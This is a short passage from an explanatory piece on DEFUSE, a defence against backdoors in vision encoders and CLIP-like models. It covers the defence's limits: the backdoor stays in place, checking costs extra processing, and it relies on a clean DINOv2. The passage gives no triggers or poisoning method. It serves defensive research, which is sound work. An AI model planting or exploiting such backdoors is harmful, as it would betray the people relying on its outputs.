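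Defenders can use DEFUSE without knowing the trigger, and Chen and colleagues report that it works on both purely visual encoders and models like CLIP. But it leaves the backdoor in place, so the defender has to keep checking. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues note that defences of this kind can require up to a hundred times as much processing. DEFUSE also depends on DINOv2 being clean, and a defender who trusts that it is could often build the classifier on DINOv2 instead.
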